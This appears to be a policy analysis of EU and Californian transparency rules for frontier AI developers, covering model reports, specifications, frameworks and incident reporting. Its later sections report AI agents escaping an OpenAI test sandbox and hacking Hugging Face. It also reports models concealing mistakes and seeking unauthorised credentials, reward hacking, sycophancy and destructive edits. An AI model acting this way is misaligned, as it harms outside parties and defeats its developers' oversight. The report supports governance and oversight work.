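Measure 7.3 requires the provider to describe how it identified and modelled the risks, what it assumed about the model's use, and how likely and severe it thinks the harm would be, both with and without its safeguards. It may express an estimate as a probability distribution or as a single word such as "moderate". It must include all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk and explain the tasks, the scoring and the comparison with human performance. It must also explain its elicitation, the technical work of getting the best performance out of a model. For each relevant evaluation, it must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples are valuable because they let a reader see some of the model's behaviour directly instead of relying only on the provider's summary.

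The same measure requires a description of every safety mitigation and its limitations. For instance, Samwald and colleagues write that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make that behaviour harder to identify later. Engineers may know about side effects like this long before anyone has measured them, so it's useful that the Code explicitly requires providers to describe them. The provider also describes its security measures and, in general terms, its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

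Under Measure 7.4, the provider attaches any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers and explains how it chose the evaluators. If no independent evaluator tested the model, the provider must justify that. One accepted reason is that the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. Another is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which means, among other things, that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. The reference model can be one that went on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A provider can therefore skip outside evaluation of a new model because it is similarly safe to an older one that never had a Model Report.

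Measure 7.5 covers changes that could affect how everyone manages systemic risk, such as a new architecture or a cheaper way to train a model across many sites. Another is a model whose chain-of-thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, has become harder for people to read, which would weaken any safeguard that depends on reading it.

Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update its safety report when something materially undermines its justification, such as new tools, further training, a serious incident or a better evaluation method. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it normally sends an update at least every six months. The AI Office has encouraged signatories to look beyond pre-release tests, and CADE reports that the Office showed them how usage data can add to the risk assessment.

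Measure 7.7 sets the delivery dates and allows a delay of up to 15 business days. A provider that delays must still send an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes. The office may therefore have the provider's reasons for three weeks before it sees the supporting evidence, while the model is already on the market.

The medicines fault would probably not appear in these reports, even if the model had systemic risk. Providers must consider risks to public health, but a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model could also omit a warning in Polish. The chapter names four risks that every provider must analyse: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. If a fault falls outside these four,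 the provider can exclude it before testing for it.

### The model specification

Several developers wrote model specifications before the Code existed. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, called a constitution. The Code requires developers to document the principles a model should follow, how it should rank principles and instructions when they conflict, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt, meaning the instructions the model receives before a user writes anything.

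The Code doesn't say how detailed any of this must be. Chan argues that the specification is meant to help the AI Office assess whether a provider's safeguards fit the risks, so a principle needs enough detail to settle any question that could significantly affect systemic risk. "Do not assist with the construction of CBRN weapons" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) isn't detailed enough, because it leaves open whether the model may explain general facts about such weapons. One added clause could settle that, so the specification doesn't have to be long.

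The same reasoning limits what a provider must write about conflicts. Thirty principles make 435 pairs, and Chan puts the number of potential conflicts in OpenAI's Model Spec at more than 800, excluding conflicts with instructions. Addressing them all would take an unreasonable amount of work. Chan would require an answer only for conflicts that could significantly affect systemic risk, such as those between honesty and withholding dangerous information, or between a user's instructions and a command hidden in a web page.

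Omissions are harder to detect than vague wording. For example, an earlier version of Claude's constitution contained no principles on how autonomously the model should act, although autonomy is relevant to loss of control. Chan suggests comparing the specification with the company's other statements. If a company advertises that its model can work alone for hours, it presumably has intentions about autonomy, and the AI Office can ask why the specification omits them.

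Chan also argues that a provider must submit the system prompt of every product in which it uses the model. For example, xAI instructed Grok 4 to stay non-partisan on political questions in its own chat assistant, but this instruction was missing when other developers used the model through its programming interface. As of March 2026, xAI had published its prompts and Anthropic had published those for its apps, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published none. The AI Office can compare the prompts it receives with those that outsiders have extracted from the products, although the extracted prompts may be unreliable.

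This is Chan's reading of the Code, and the AI Office might read it differently. It seems sensible, because without a rule like this a provider could satisfy the requirement with a page of good intentions. Chan explicitly limits the rule to behaviour relevant to systemic risk, so a provider could leave out how its model should answer questions about aspirin.

A detailed specification makes a model much easier to judge. Suppose the provider of the medicines model had written that the model must warn users about dangerous drug combinations in every language it supports. A 40 percent failure rate in Polish would then plainly violate the provider's own standard, and the AI Office would no longer have to argue about what the standard should be. Chan makes a similar point about the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's Model Spec said that models should not be sycophantic, which gave the company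 a baseline for recognising the problem and withdrawing the update.

But nobody could have learned from the specification that the thumbs-up reward had helped cause the problem. A specification describes how the provider wants the model to behave, and when the model behaves differently, the cause is usually in its training.

The system prompt is a partial exception because it acts directly on the model. An investigator can remove or change a line and see whether the behaviour changes, which takes minutes and no retraining. If the Polish warnings came back after an instruction to keep answers short was removed, the investigator would have found a cause and a likely fix. If a fault arose in training, this test can at most rule out the prompt as its cause.

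### From a test score to a decision to release

Providers describe a model in the Model Documentation Form, but in a Model Report they have to argue that the model's risks are acceptable. This makes the report similar to a safety case, a structured argument for a system's safety that some researchers want developers to write. A description can be true and still useless, but readers can test an argument by challenging its premises, often without knowing how engineers trained the model.

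*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, written by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. One of its tiers covers cyberattacks. A model reaches this tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer must check the identity of users who want its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for criminal use, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. A developer whose models have already passed this tier would need to define a higher one.

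Suppose a provider adopts this tier and gives a new model ten eight-hour challenges, of which it solves three. The provider then writes in its Model Report:

> The model solved 30 percent of eight-hour challenges, below the 50 percent that defines our cyber tier. This 20-percentage-point gap is our safety margin, so the risk is acceptable without identity checks.

An outside reader could first object that ten challenges are too few. A model that can solve half of all such challenges would still solve three or fewer out of ten about 17 percent of the time. If the provider had used 40 challenges and the model had solved 12, the score would also be 30 percent, but a model that can solve half would score that low less than 1 percent of the time.

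The reader could then open the five random samples. Perhaps two of them stop partway through a promising attack because the model ran out of computing budget. If both attacks had succeeded with a larger budget, the model would have solved five out of ten and reached the tier. To raise this doubt, the reader must be able to recognise that an unfinished attack was promising, but doesn't need to know how the model was trained. Recognising a promising attack also takes some tacit knowledge, but the AI Office could hire people who have it.

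METR's sample shows how a provider could deal with both objections in advance. It calls for disclosing the sample size and statistical power, reviewing the tests for broken tasks, and running the model until more computing stops helping or costs as much as a skilled human would. A fuller answer along these lines might be:

> The model solved 12 of 40 eight-hour challenges. We increased its computing power until adding more made no difference. We read every failed attempt and repeated three that a software fault had spoiled. Outsiders may get better results from the model than we did, so we would treat any score above 40 percent as reaching the tier. We will test again if we give the model new tools.

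This gives the AI Office much more to check and shows when it should check again. But METR warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto the capacity for real-world harm, so the model might be more or less dangerous than its score suggests. The answer also doesn't explain why the model is good at hacking or what would reduce that ability. The AI Office can reject the first version of the argument without knowing this, because the framework already lists the safeguards that apply if the model has reached the tier. It would need to know more if those safeguards failed, for example if the model refused harmful requests in English but not in Polish.

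### Where METR's sample goes further than the Code

In the November 2025 version of its sample framework, which also takes account of California's law, METR says it doesn't believe the framework is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. The August version leaves blanks for the tier on harmful manipulation, the forecast of when a model will pass the cyber tier, and the reasons for the timing of tests. A company has to use its own judgement to fill these in. Forecasting seems to be difficult for the signatories too, since CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes it as a key topic at another of their meetings with the AI Office.

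The most original part of METR's sample is a list of what a developer should tell the people who evaluate its models. The Code requires that evaluators get the model specification, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate. METR adds details that engineers would normally mention only in conversation. It asks whether any training might have silently reduced a dangerous capability, making the test result look too reassuring, and whether the developer rewarded the model for reasoning that looks acceptable, which would make the chain-of-thought less trustworthy. It also asks for any notable features of the model, such as being "prone to reward hacking" (finding ways to score well without doing the task) or working better at the medium reasoning setting than at the high one.

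These questions solve much of Collins's problem of mismatched saliences. METR also wants several researchers at the company to check the answers for omissions, and it asks for anything else they consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be. These requests are practical, because METR based the list partly on the kinds of information it received when it evaluated GPT-5.

However, the Code doesn't ensure that the AI Office receives this information. A Model Report must describe the access and resources evaluators had and includes their reports where available, but it need not include everything the developer told them. An official could read that the evaluators had four weeks and full access to the model without learning about the tip on the reasoning setting.

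### The provider as its own judge

A provider writes its framework, chooses its tiers, runs many of the tests and then decides whether it has passed. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the AI Office therefore has to enforce the law using definitions it has little power over. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. These choices affect a model's safety, but Martino Lena says nobody compels companies to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating how companies make them.

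GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identifies a related problem in biology, where providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report risks. Their methods, baselines and formats differ, so the AI Office can't easily compare results across companies. A model that one provider places just below its own risk tier might be above another provider's tier.

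The objection goes a little too far as a claim about what signatories must disclose. They have to justify their criteria for accepting risk, describe how they decided to proceed, and keep track of key decisions. The Code doesn't mention the decision to stop testing, but it would be hard to argue that this isn't a key decision in assessing a risk. However, the provider chooses which decisions to treat as key, as it does in the Model Documentation Form.

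Independent evaluators offer a stronger answer because they can contradict the provider. The Code partly protects them by requiring that they not depend financially on the provider beforehand and that they control the publication of their findings. They also get adequate time, which the Code suggests should be at least 20 business days in most cases, and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They can show that a model solves more hacking challenges than its provider claimed, but not that the tier should be set at eight hours, because that depends on how much risk society should accept.

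The AI Office can also check the documents' claims by demanding more information and running its own evaluations, and it can request corrective measures. Mondaq reports that its first formal requests covered security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to go further and place EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which would let officials watch people make some of these choices.

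Officials can also hear from employees directly. Help Net Security describes a tool that lets people who work with a provider report concerns to the AI Office anonymously, through a secure inbox where officials can ask follow-up questions. An engineer could tell the office that the provider had stopped testing just as the scores began to rise, even if the Model Report gave only the last score.

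## What California's transparency reports record

California's SB 53 makes developers publish most of what it asks for, so journalists and rival companies can read it as soon as the state can. California has no equivalent of the AI Office. Developers send a few confidential documents to the Office of Emergency Services, an agency known mainly for disaster response, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. An outsider will probably be the first to notice an error in a published report.

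### Who has to write, and about which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The EU normally presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that amount. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. But the wording seems to require the developer itself to have used that much computation, so a firm that lightly adapts another company's frontier model probably falls outside the act.

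Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with little revenue could therefore spend a billion dollars of its investors' money on training and have to publish only a short report. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether these definitions should change.

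| Document | Who writes it | Who can read it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Reviewed every year; material changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report, basic items | All frontier developers | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Transparency report, risk summaries | Large frontier developers | The public | By the same date |
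| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |

Apart from the basic items, these documents all concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than a billion dollars in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

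The medicines fault meets none of these conditions. Even if the bad advice in Polish harmed 200 people over a year, each would be a separate case, and advice about medicines isn't on the list. A large developer could know about the fault, leave it out of every risk summary, and still comply with this part of the law.

### The shortest report that complies

Every frontier developer must publish seven things about a new model: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Apart from the web address, the provider of the medicines model could manage this in 34 words:

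> This model was released on 3 March 2026. It supports English, Polish and 38 other languages, and it produces text. It is intended for general assistance at home and at work, and not for unlawful use. You can contact us through the form on our website.

Only the list of languages is relevant to the fault. If the provider lists Polish as supported, a regulator can argue that Polish users should have received the same warnings as English ones, though the act doesn't define "supported". The report contains nothing about the data, training or reward signals. Even the EU's Model Documentation Form, with its 400 words on training, would give an investigator far more to start from.

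A large developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. These can help a reader judge the model, but the word "summaries" gives the developer a lot of freedom. For the earlier hacking tests, the developer could write only that the model "remained below our cyber threshold", without giving the number of challenges or any samples of the model's work, which would let a reader question the result. The act encourages developers to go beyond the minimum but doesn't require it.

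The developer may also black out parts of what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 gives no California agency a right to the full text, whereas the AI Office has that right for Model Reports. To obtain it, the state would have to rely on its powers under other laws or on a lawsuit.

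A transparency report describes the model on the day of release. A developer that discovers the cause of a fault three months later need not add it to the report. The developer must publish a new report only when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version, and its own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic might not require a new report.

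### What a system card adds

Developers can publish the required items as part of a larger document, and the act mentions system cards by name. Leading developers published system cards long before SB 53, so for them the law mostly made a small part of their existing practice mandatory. A company could cut a 200-page card to five pages without necessarily breaking the law.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, partly explains a failure in its coding models and describes how OpenAI addressed it, although SB 53 required neither. During training, OpenAI noticed that the models were more likely to destroy existing work when they encountered a user's edits. It added a simulated user to the reinforcement learning who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and it rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

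An investigator could learn from that passage what set off the misbehaviour and what kind of training the company used against it. That is useful and more than the formal answers in the EU's form are likely to contain. But the passage doesn't explain why users' edits had this effect on the models. It also omits the strength of the reward and the remedies that engineers tried and abandoned, so another developer with the same problem would know roughly what to do but not how much of it.

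OpenAI has published its fullest explanations of causes outside its system cards. It described the origins of the sycophantic update and of the goblins in separate posts, after releasing the models concerned. This is partly because a system card written for release day can only cover faults that testing has already found.

### What developers disclose in practice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each of which specifies a piece of information and what counts as disclosing it. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves, with some help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand.

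The average score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so a low score may partly reflect how little effort a company made to answer.

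The 2024 average was 58, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises caution because the criteria changed and several companies were new. In October 2026, it still described the 2025 edition as the current one. Some companies did stop disclosing information, however. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

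The index's 34 "upstream" indicators, which cover the data, computation and other resources that go into a model, are the most relevant to anyone looking for the cause of a fault. They include the mix of languages and the mix of subjects in the training data. An investigator of the medicines fault who had both could at least guess whether the model had seen much Polish medical text. Training data and computation were among the topics on which companies disclosed least, and none of SB 53's seven basic items falls in this group. A company could therefore comply with the law and gain almost nothing on the upstream indicators.

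Companies disclosed more about their tests, but Wan and colleagues found that outsiders often couldn't reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. This weakens the results as evidence, since a model that has already seen the questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The index appeared in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline but can't show whether the law has worked.

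### A standard that the developer writes for itself

The most demanding part of SB 53 is the frontier AI framework. A large developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, its security, and its handling of risks from internal use. It must then comply with what it wrote or risk a civil penalty. Before the law, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked little more than embarrassment. The law still lets each company set its own thresholds.

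Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the act (SB 53) "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It contrasts the act with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required audits and prohibited some releases, but which the governor vetoed. The criticism is a little harsh, because large developers must also summarise the results of their risk assessments, and the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about them unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But enforcing that prohibition requires someone to find out that a statement is false, and ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney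 General's suspicions.

The penalties are also modest. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) caps them at $1 million per violation, depending on severity, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer faces no fine under it for failing to publish even the 34-word report. The state can also sue under older laws. Its November 2026 suit against OpenAI alleges public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

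Within weeks, it became clear how hard it is to judge a company by its own framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as having reached the High level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework, and therefore SB 53. It read the framework as requiring extra safeguards against misalignment (behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions) for a model at that level, and said OpenAI had released this one without them.

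OpenAI denied this and called the framework's wording ambiguous. It said it meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

An outsider can assess the first half of this defence by reading the framework, much as a court would read a contract. If OpenAI meant the safeguards to apply only under two conditions, it could have said so, and it seems wrong for a company to benefit from the vagueness of its own rule. The second half is harder to check because there is no settled test for long-range autonomy. The answer therefore depends partly on what OpenAI's experts have learned from working with the model, which a regulator can't get from the system card. A regulator can usually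 judge a model without much tacit knowledge, but not if the standard includes a condition that only the developer's staff can assess.

The dispute also shows that companies have an incentive to write vague frameworks, because critics can more easily show that a company has violated a framework that has precise thresholds and firm promises. SB 53 requires the framework to address ten subjects but doesn't say how precisely.

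### Frameworks that change

When a developer changes its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version within 30 days and to justify any material modification. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification". A developer can also justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often this happens. It covers the safety frameworks of 12 developers and compares 12 pairs of successive versions, commitment by commitment. A change counts as material if it affects, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold, or how strongly it binds the company. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

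Eight of the pairs came with such an account, and together they contained 392 material changes. For 118 of these, the account contained no hint of the change. For another 134, it named the commitment or the general type of commitment but left out the substance or the direction of the change. Zhu's strict "silent revision rate" counts both groups, which gives 252 out of 392, or 64 percent. The lenient rate counts only the first group and is 30 percent.

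The lower figure is probably the better guide for a regulator with enough staff to compare two texts, since they could follow up even a vague hint. Claude models did the first round of coding under Zhu's direction and other Claude models checked it, but no second person coded the changes independently. The lower figure is also more reliable, because the models mostly agreed with Zhu on which changes the developer had left out entirely, but disagreed more on whether it had announced a change fully or only in part.

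In one of the changes, Google DeepMind reworded a threshold for models that speed up AI research from "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of progress to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Someone judging a model against the old text could have measured progress and compared it with a number, but under the new text they would first have to settle what "substantially" means and which years count as historical.

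Most changes to existing commitments made the frameworks weaker. Across all 12 pairs, developers materially altered 306 existing commitments, and in 230 cases they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. By the strict measure, developers failed to identify 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. Some of these omissions may be unintentional, because people who list changes tend to record the ones they had in mind and overlook the rest, which resembles Collins's mismatched saliences. But as Zhu notes, this doesn't explain why weakenings go unmentioned more often than strengthenings. Companies may prefer to talk about what they have added, and Zhu doesn't claim that they hide the rest on purpose.

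There is no sign yet that SB 53 has helped. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three pairs completed before the law took effect and 67 percent for the five completed afterwards, but eight pairs are far too few to attribute the rise to the law. Zhu argues that the law requires the wrong thing and that developers should instead have to list every material change and its direction.

A marked-up copy showing every edit would largely solve the problem, and Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions. It didn't publish one for the largest revision, which contained 86 material changes, including 27 that Anthropic's account of the revision didn't even hint at. Anthropic also has a compliance framework, whose section on updates closely follows the wording of SB 53. The company lists the changes in each version of this framework but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders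 can't check the list. In a dispute over a model released last winter, the regulator would need to see the commitments that applied at the time.

### Models that stay inside the company

Transparency reports cover only models that a developer makes available to others. A company can use its most capable model internally for a year to write code and run experiments without publishing anything specific about it. The company's framework has to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and the company must review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that the law doesn't define "extensively". It might refer to the number of employees who use the model, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results.

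The state learns about these models mainly through the summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are exempt from the public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. They contain the developer's conclusions about risk, but the law doesn't require the underlying test data. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a model that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes every day in February and connects to more internal tools. By March it may be a very different model, but if the company considers each change minor, nothing prompts a new disclosure before the next quarterly summary.

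Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that Anthropic has about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any time, and that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development. This means that Claude takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews the work. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months, including cases where models had concealed mistakes or looked for credentials they weren't authorised to have. OpenAI described its disclosures as voluntary.

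*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of questions that a more useful summary might cover. The questions apply to any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models, even if customers can use it too. The table gives one question from each category, and the right-hand column applies it to the medicines case, assuming the provider used an internal model to help train the public one.

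| Category | Question for the developer | Use to an investigator of the medicines fault |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How does the internal model relate to the public ones? | Shows whether both could have inherited the fault from the same source |
| Usage | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | Shows whether anyone at the company is likely to remember the brevity reward |
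| Safety mitigations | How has the developer stress-tested its safeguards? | Little direct use, unless the safeguards also check generated training data |
| Governance | Which worrying behaviours does the developer monitor, and how will it respond? | Shows whether anyone was looking for missing warnings |

The question about human review seems the most valuable. If an AI agent added the brevity reward and nobody examined it, no engineer can recall the decision for a regulator, and the investigator should ask for the agent's logs. If an expert did review it, the investigator knows there is someone to question. The first question matters too. The goblin habit, for example, spread when OpenAI reused a model's outputs as training material.

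Charnock and colleagues accept that such answers could reveal a company's research strategy to competitors, or push rivals to automate faster. They propose publishing only general summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. They also suggest reporting test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. This looks feasible, but a company's answers can't cover problems it doesn't know about. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, which Anthropic presumably didn't know about.

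Employees are the other source of information about internal models. SB 53 protects "covered employees" who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the term covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who adjusts the reward for short answers may not have that responsibility, yet may know more than anyone about why a model misbehaves. Older California law still protects that engineer if they report a breach of the act, but developers don't have to give them access to the new channel.

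### New York and federal policy

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies much of SB 53. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds the provisions on internal use nearly identical, including the undefined term "extensively" and the quarterly summaries. New York's main addition is a register. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's financial regulator before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and renew it every two years. New York can use the register to see which companies it supervises, whereas California has to work that out for itself, but the register doesn't list the companies' internal models. New York's law has no whistleblower protections like California's and applies only to models with some connection to the state. Neither law provides for independent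 verification of what developers report.

This similarity is probably not a coincidence. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills failed and the more modest ones, which resemble what companies already do, became law. Resembling existing practice made SB 53 easier to pass and helps explain why the minimum report adds so little to what large developers were already publishing.

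The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws but has not so far overridden SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws, a March 2026 White House framework, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. None of these is a statute. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Otherwise it remains in force, and in July the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) advised companies to check whether it applied to them.

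A state may still scale back its law before any court rules on it. Colorado replaced its broader AI Act in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as California. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the original text would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state would have to legislate in those areas to get fuller records than SB 53 provides. In November, one of the bill's sponsors proposed a federal minimum instead, which would let more protective state laws stand, but she has published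 only an outline.

That version may have better prospects in the new Congress because Democrats won majorities in both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). At the start of December there was still no comprehensive federal law, and panellists in Washington disagreed about how far one should override state laws (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If Congress adopts a minimum, someone will also have to decide what makes a state law more protective. New York's register would be an early test, because it tells the state more about who the developers are without requiring them to disclose more about their models.

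## What regulators learned from incident reports and requests in 2026

Developers write an incident report after a failure, when they have a specific event to explain and more reason to look for its cause than they had at release. The biggest challenge for these reports so far began in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Authorities in Europe and the United States spent the rest of the year trying to learn what had happened and how often.

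### What an incident report must contain

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Under the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, signatories must begin with the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, and the evidence that it was involved. They must also describe their own response and recommend how the authorities should respond. Signatories can leave the root-cause analysis for a later report. It covers the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguard failures. Signatories must also report related patterns from their monitoring, such as near misses.

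SB 53 requires much less. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services when the incident happened, why it qualifies as a "critical safety incident", and whether it involved internal use of a model, and must include "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

| | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Signatories that provide a model with systemic risk | All frontier developers |
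| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from a loss of control or from stolen or altered weights; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
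| First deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours to police or another suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Start of the deadline | The provider learns that its model was involved | The developer discovers the incident |
| Explanation of the cause | Root-cause analysis | None |
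| Later reports | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final one within 60 days after that | Optional |

If the medicines model had systemic risk, an incident report under the Code could finally bring its fault to the AI Office's attention. Suppose a woman in Kraków dies after following the model's advice. The provider could leave the missing warnings out of its Model Report because they aren't a systemic risk, but a death is a serious incident. The root-cause analysis might read:

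> The user asked in Polish whether she could take two medicines together. The model answered in one sentence and gave no warning. Our safety training covers this combination in English, but the effect did not carry over to Polish.

This identifies the input, the output and the failed safeguard, so it arguably does what the Code asks. But it doesn't go back as far as the reward for brevity, which had removed the warnings that the safety training then had to restore. The Code doesn't specify how far back the analysis must go, and the provider may honestly believe it has found the root cause. Under SB 53 the death wouldn't count as an incident, because it involved neither a catastrophic risk nor a loss of control.

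### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models, running as agents, could find and exploit software weaknesses in a sandbox, a test environment meant to have no connection to the outside world. The agents got out, and several hundred of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, where they were active for about two and a half days. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions between 9 and 13 July, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets, whose names and files suggested links to tests of hacking ability.

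Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI announced its part in it on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Gizmodo puts the delay at about a week.

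The delay shows a weakness in both sets of deadlines. The Code gives a provider five days to report a cyberattack, but the count starts when the provider learns that its model was involved. OpenAI could have reported well over a week after the agents' first recorded actions and still met the deadline. A company that watches its agents closely has to report sooner than one that doesn't. The Code suggests that providers look for incidents in press reports, social media, research and incident databases, and make it easy for outsiders to report them. Those sources suit harm from a product on sale, but in July the earliest evidence was in OpenAI's own test systems.

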